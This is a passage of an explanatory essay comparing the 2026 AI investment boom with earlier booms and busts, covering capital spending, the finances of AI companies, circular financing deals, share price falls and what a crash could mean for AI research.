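Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument that a technology can work and still take effect slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around it, which took decades. They treat improving AI methods, building useful products and changing the habits of people and institutions as separate processes, the last being the slowest. By one estimate they cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On this view, a small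 effect on output despite a billion users is not a sign of a bust.

These adoption figures are more than two years old, from before agents could do a day's work. The main objection to the comparison with electricity is that a motor could not help redesign the factory, whereas an agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records. AI also already seems to be speeding up the development of better AI at Anthropic. If this continues, the slow part of adoption could become faster too.

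It would not remove every delay, since agents do not run clinical trials or decide who is responsible for a mistake. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree that models fall short today. They complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor judgement about research, although one had "no confidence" that a human advantage in ideas would last. By March 2028 their agents could be doing most of a research team's work while people still choose the questions and catch the errors. OpenAI would then have missed its goal, even though its agents would be doing far more than anything sellers promised in 1988.

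## Is the money following the same course?

In 1988 DARPA approved $33 million for neural networks, or about $92 million today, as American consumer prices have risen roughly 2.8-fold since then. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending (money put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips) of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At the higher figure, the four companies would together spend an average of about $84 million an hour, and would match DARPA's whole programme in about 66 minutes.

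| Sum from the first boom | At the time | In today's dollars | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's programme, approved in 1988 | $33 million | $92 million | 66 minutes |
| The original proposal to DARPA, 1988 | $390 million | $1.1 billion | 13 hours |
| NeuralWare's sales in 1988, at most | $3 million | $8.4 million | 6 minutes |
| Nestor's revenue, year to June 1991 | $2.46 million | $6 million | 4 minutes |
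| Market value of Neuromedical Systems, January 1996 | $700 million | $1.5 billion | 18 hours |

Not all of the $740 billion is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but even a tenth of it would be far more than anyone spent on neural networks around 1990. The full $740 billion equals about 2.3 per cent of the American economy, although some of the building is abroad. DARPA's programme, at about $14 million a year, was roughly 0.0003 per cent of the American economy in 1988.

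The spending has also grown very quickly. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald puts at 84 per cent of what they spent in all of 2024. So they must have spent about $250 billion that year, a third of what they plan to spend in 2026.

### Customers who pay

The customers of today's AI companies come back and spend more, unlike many buyers of development kits in the first boom. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had revenue of about $400 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in almost $17 billion, more than in the previous six months. Its November securities filing shows quarterly growth slowing from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent, but the slower rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a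 year.

Its suppliers are growing too. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier, and made a profit of $65.3 billion, Xinhua reported in November. In July, *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Alphabet's cloud revenue had risen 82 per cent. In October, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) again reported strong cloud growth at both companies.

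These figures count some of the same demand more than once. A software company pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays a cloud company to run its models, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, so one customer's money can appear in three companies' revenue. The first payment is the best evidence of demand, because it comes from someone who wants to use the product. But nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers, so it depends heavily on keeping them.

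Most of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 came from accounting charges, not from money the company spent. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. This and similar charges made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year. The operating loss for those six months was $693 million, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

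Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the buildings and machines in data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 per cent a year. If "cover" means reaching exactly 100 per cent, the yearly cost after two years will be about 1.43 × 1.64² ≈ 3.8 times what it is today.

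Alphabet's cloud business and Nvidia are both growing by more than 64 per cent, so the target is achievable. But growth rates usually fall as companies get larger, and at 30 per cent growth, which would be excellent in most industries, revenue would cover only about 63 per cent of the cost.

### Bills for the next ten years

By its share offering in November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, roughly half of it by 2030, according to Global Rift. That half comes to about $110 billion a year over the next four years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Revenue would need to grow by about 65 per cent to cover the average annual bill, and that would leave nothing for salaries. An earlier draft of the company's prospectus listed at least $518 billion in computing contracts, about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel.

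OpenAI has promised even more, about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue tripled to $5.7 billion, and it used up $3.7 billion in cash. It does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need revenue of nearly $200 billion a year. HSBC analysts have estimated that its plans require $207 billion more than it has secured. Nestor also needed new investors, but no supplier would have believed a promise from it of ten years of payments.

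The large technology companies can afford much bigger mistakes, though they have less money to spare than before. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its business after capital spending. Global Rift reports that it was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta in the third quarter. At Amazon it was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, partly because its new data centres were running late.

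These four companies and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion in 2026, three times as much as in the previous year. The largest cloud companies now issue 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Their share was below 1 per cent in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

The companies still report large profits because accountants spread the cost of a machine over its working life. If a company buys $100 million of chips that last four years, it pays $100 million now but subtracts only $25 million from this year's profit and the other $75 million from profits over the next three years. Profits therefore look better than the cash accounts while spending rises fast. Global Rift expects the real test in 2027 and 2028, when these costs, the refinancing of debts and the computing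 contracts all come due.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) treat the spending itself as a forecast. They observe that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their investment, and they calculate how large a productivity boom would match that investment. The result suggests what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly. It is weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, and managers may also be investing because they fear falling behind a rival more than losing money.

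### Paying your own customers

Some suppliers invest in the companies that buy from them. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer. In return, the developer promises to rent $30 billion of computing over five years, or $6 billion a year. The developer starts with $2 billion a year from its own customers and, for simplicity, has no other costs. The table shows what happens if that income doubles every year and if it never grows.

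| Year | Rent due | Customer income if it doubles | Money left | Customer income if flat | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | none, with $2 billion unpaid |

In both cases the cloud company reports $6 billion of sales in the first year, $4 billion of which is its own money coming back. An outsider who sees only its accounts cannot tell the good deal from the bad one.

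If customer income stays flat, the developer runs out of money halfway through the third year. By then it has paid $15 billion in rent, $10 billion of it with the cloud company's money. It can pay only $5 billion of the remaining $15 billion, so the cloud company loses $10 billion in expected sales. The same shortfall probably makes the cloud company's shares in the developer worthless at the same time, and if the cloud company borrowed to build the data centre, it still has to repay the loan.

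For its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals announced since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the totals at about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue. According to Stan, the firms receiving the money owe about $320 billion of the debt. They have therefore raised about $620 billion through these deals, less than half of what they have promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or further investors.

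The IMF has become more worried during the year. In April it thought trouble at firms relying on circular financing would have only a modest effect on financial stability. In October it named a fall in AI shares and debt as one of three main risks to markets. In mid-November its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). That is close to the October figures, which total $950 billion, 68 per cent of it debt.

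Circular deals can be sensible. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, which has promised each of them about $110 billion for computing. Given how Anthropic's sales have grown, these deals look much more like the first case in the table than the second. But circular deals make revenue from AI developers a less reliable sign of demand than revenue from a bank or a hospital, and they tie companies together so that one failure can damage several. Telephone equipment makers learned this after 2000. They had lent new telecom companies money to buy their equipment, and many of the borrowers went bankrupt.

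### The fall in AI shares

Investors began to lose confidence in the summer of 2026. PYMNTS reported in July that investors were more concerned about Alphabet's spending than pleased with its cloud revenue. After the October results, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that fears about AI spending had helped take $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms.

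On 5 November the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25 per cent, its worst day since March 2020. That left it more than a third below its June peak, according to Rastogi's *Dead Load* (2026). The stock market in Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, had its largest ever one-day fall in index points. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) linked this to uncertainty about American policy on data centres after the midterm elections. Part of the fall was therefore about politics, and it is weak evidence of whether customers were disappointed with the technology.

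Anthropic went ahead with its share offering two weeks later. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest first sale of shares in history. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November but fell below the offer price within days (CNA, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). On 24 November, their fourth day of trading, they closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). That was 27 per cent below the opening price and 1 per cent below the offer price.

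Even after this fall, Anthropic was worth almost $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Neuromedical Systems, the cervical smear company, was worth about 200 times its yearly revenue in January 1996. Anthropic's price looks moderate by that standard, but it still depends on a lot of growth. If Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, its revenue would have to grow more than fourfold for this price to equal 20 times profit, an ordinary level for a large company.

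In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, James Mackintosh (2026) of the Wall Street Journal compared share price falls in 2000 and 2026 for seven companies that were prominent in the dot-com years and still exist. He measured the 2000 falls from the year's high to the end of December, and the 2026 falls from the high to late November.

| Company | Fall in 2000 (%) | Fall in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
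| Intel | 60 | 64 |
| Oracle | 37 | 60 |
| Cisco | 52 | 30 |
| Micron | 63 | 53 |
| Qualcomm | 54 | 42 |
| Seagate | 37 | 60 |
| Nvidia | 62 | 48 |
| Average of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The averages are almost identical, but all seven companies survived the dot-com bust, so the list leaves out the many that lost everything. The damage in 2000 was therefore worse than the table shows, and nobody yet knows which of today's companies will fail.

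The wider market looked similar in 2000 and 2026. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell almost 15 per cent from its high by the end of 2000 and was 12 per cent below its high when Mackintosh wrote. Investors moved money into safer shares, such as utilities in 2000 and health care in 2026. The dot-com fall then contributed to a recession, and shares fell heavily again in 2001. No recession had followed by late November 2026, so the comparison covers only the first year of the dot-com bust, which lasted more than two years.

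### Railways or the dot-com years?

The neural network bust offers little guidance to a fall on this scale, because the companies were so small that most investors would not have noticed if they had all failed at once. EconoFact, a website that explains economic policy, describes two kinds of bubble that offer better comparisons. In one, investors hoping for higher prices push shares far above the value of the businesses, as in the dot-com years. In the other, companies build far more than customers currently need, often with borrowed money, as American railway companies did in the nineteenth century.

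Today's building is similar in scale to that of the railways. The historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in Fortune (2026) that the American network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Railway building averaged about 2.5 per cent of the country's output through the 1870s and 1880s, close to the 2.3 per cent that the four technology companies plan to spend this year. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, also thinks the railways may be the only match. He argues that technology, credit, property and government policy each tend to drive bubbles, and that all four are at work now. These categories are broad enough to fit many booms, but the borrowing figures strongly support his point about credit.

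However, a railway lasts much longer than a chip. Analysts expect most AI processors to be useful for three to five years, according to ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). If a company spends $100 billion on chips that last four years, it must earn $25 billion a year to recover the price, before paying for electricity. If it spent the same amount on track that lasts 40 years, it would need to earn only $2.5 billion a year. Railway companies that went bankrupt left lines that their successors could use for decades. An AI company that failed in 2028 would leave useful buildings and power connections, but many of its chips would already be old.

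American investment in telecom equipment also surged in the dot-com years, from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, and then fell, according to ifeng's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), a Chinese opinion article on whether AI will repeat the internet bubble. That investment more than doubled in four years, while spending by the four technology companies has tripled in two. The article still calls a full repeat unlikely, because many internet companies had no dependable profits and collapsed once they could not sell more shares, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn money from older businesses and can delay new projects.

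That is a good argument about the companies that own most of the data centres, though it was stronger in 2023. The investment firm PIMCO estimates that capital spending will take about 94 per cent of the largest cloud companies' operating cash in 2026 and 2027, up from 40 per cent in 2023, according to Global Rift. The argument does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no older business, or to the smaller firms that borrow to rent out chips. The railways are therefore the closer match for the debt and construction, and the dot-com years are the closer match for share prices. The largest builders in both periods had no profitable business as large as those of today's cloud companies to fall back on.

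### Three booms in four

A broader historical comparison gives worse odds. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required building something physical. Three in four ended in a bust, according to Warren and Gildea. In those busts, which included those of British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak.

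The result depends on how Gildea chose the 200 cases, and the summary by Warren and Gildea defines neither a boom nor a bust. His count may have the same bias as the count of AI winters, because people may not remember steady, profitable building as a boom. Suppose there were 300 such booms and half ended badly. A researcher who found all 150 busts but only 50 of the 150 successes would count 200 booms and conclude that three-quarters had failed, when the real risk was one in two.

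One way around this problem is to pick booms from share prices alone, before looking at what happened next. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler took this kind of approach to American industries, using data up to 2024 and a separate set from 1871 to 1938. They found that booms did not reliably predict crashes, but that shares were more volatile afterwards, which made both large gains and large losses more likely. Their booms differ from Gildea's, because an industry's shares can soar without any construction like that of the railways, so the two findings can both be true. Still, the contrast is a reason to treat "three in four" as an upper estimate.

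Warren and Gildea also find that AI matches past busts in only some respects. The similarities are that investors can buy shares in companies that do only AI, and that outsiders provide much of the money, often as loans. But companies in the earlier busts built before they had enough paying customers, and so far AI companies have not. This difference could disappear within two years if revenue grows more slowly than the data centres. Customers can also still cut orders for chips that Nvidia and others have not yet delivered.

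### How shares can fall while the technology improves

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect, so it can fall even when the company's products are no worse than before and its profits are rising. Suppose investors expect a company to make a profit of P next year, expect that profit to grow at a rate g for ever, and want a yearly return of r. The company is then worth P/(r − g). With a profit of $10 billion, growth of 8 per cent and a required return of 10 per cent, it is worth $10 billion ÷ 0.02 = $500 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 6 per cent, the value halves to $250 billion.

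Higher interest rates can do the same damage. If safe bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too, and raising r from 10 to 12 per cent also cuts the value to $250 billion. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay translated in Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), the investor Ruchir Sharma considers this the most likely trigger. He expects bond investors worried about government debt to push up long-term rates, which would make it hard for AI companies to keep borrowing. Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that rising bond yields could depress AI shares. Share prices can be far below their peak even when a company's results are strong. Nvidia's shares had fallen 48 per cent from their high in the month it reported that its revenue had doubled.

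Competition could also keep shareholders from benefiting from better technology. Sharma notes that Chinese models cost less than the leading American ones and perform almost as well. If competition cuts the price of a task by 80 per cent and customers then buy three times as much, the sellers' revenue falls by 40 per cent (0.2 × 3 = 0.6). Customers would get far more out of AI while the companies that had borrowed to provide it struggled to pay their debts.

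Early companies can also be right about a technology and still fail. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, begins with the online toy shop eToys, whose chief executive said in 2000 that it was losing money on purpose to build its brand. Investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35 per cent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. It went bankrupt in 2001. People eventually did buy toys online, but mostly from other sellers.

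### What a crash would do to research

In 1989 the Bell Labs group needed only one workstation to train its ZIP code network, so a fall in the stock market could not have stopped such work. The leading models now need large data centres, which a company can build only with enormous revenue or investors' help. This makes frontier research much more exposed to a market fall than it was in the 1990s.

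The long contracts would make the problem worse. A developer that cannot cancel its computing contracts has to save elsewhere, and salaries and risky experiments are easier to cut. It would also have a strong reason to use its computers to serve paying customers instead of training new models. Anthropic's $81.3 billion from the share offering would protect it for a while, since its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million. But if revenue stopped, that money would cover only about nine months of its average commitments through 2030.

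A bust might benefit some researchers. If data centres stood half empty, their owners would rent them out cheaply, and universities could afford experiments that only large companies can run now. Sharma expects most of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to fail or merge, and a few survivors to keep improving the technology. Costly computing power would also push companies to look for methods that use less of it. However, the advantage of cheap chips would be short-lived, because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years.

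The size of any fall in spending matters as much as whether it happens. If the four companies halved their capital spending, it would be a severe shock to Nvidia and its shareholders, but they would still spend about $370 billion a year. The five largest technology firms spent $380 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. Developers would find it harder to train ever larger models, but they would still be adding computing power at about the pace of 2025, when progress was already fast.
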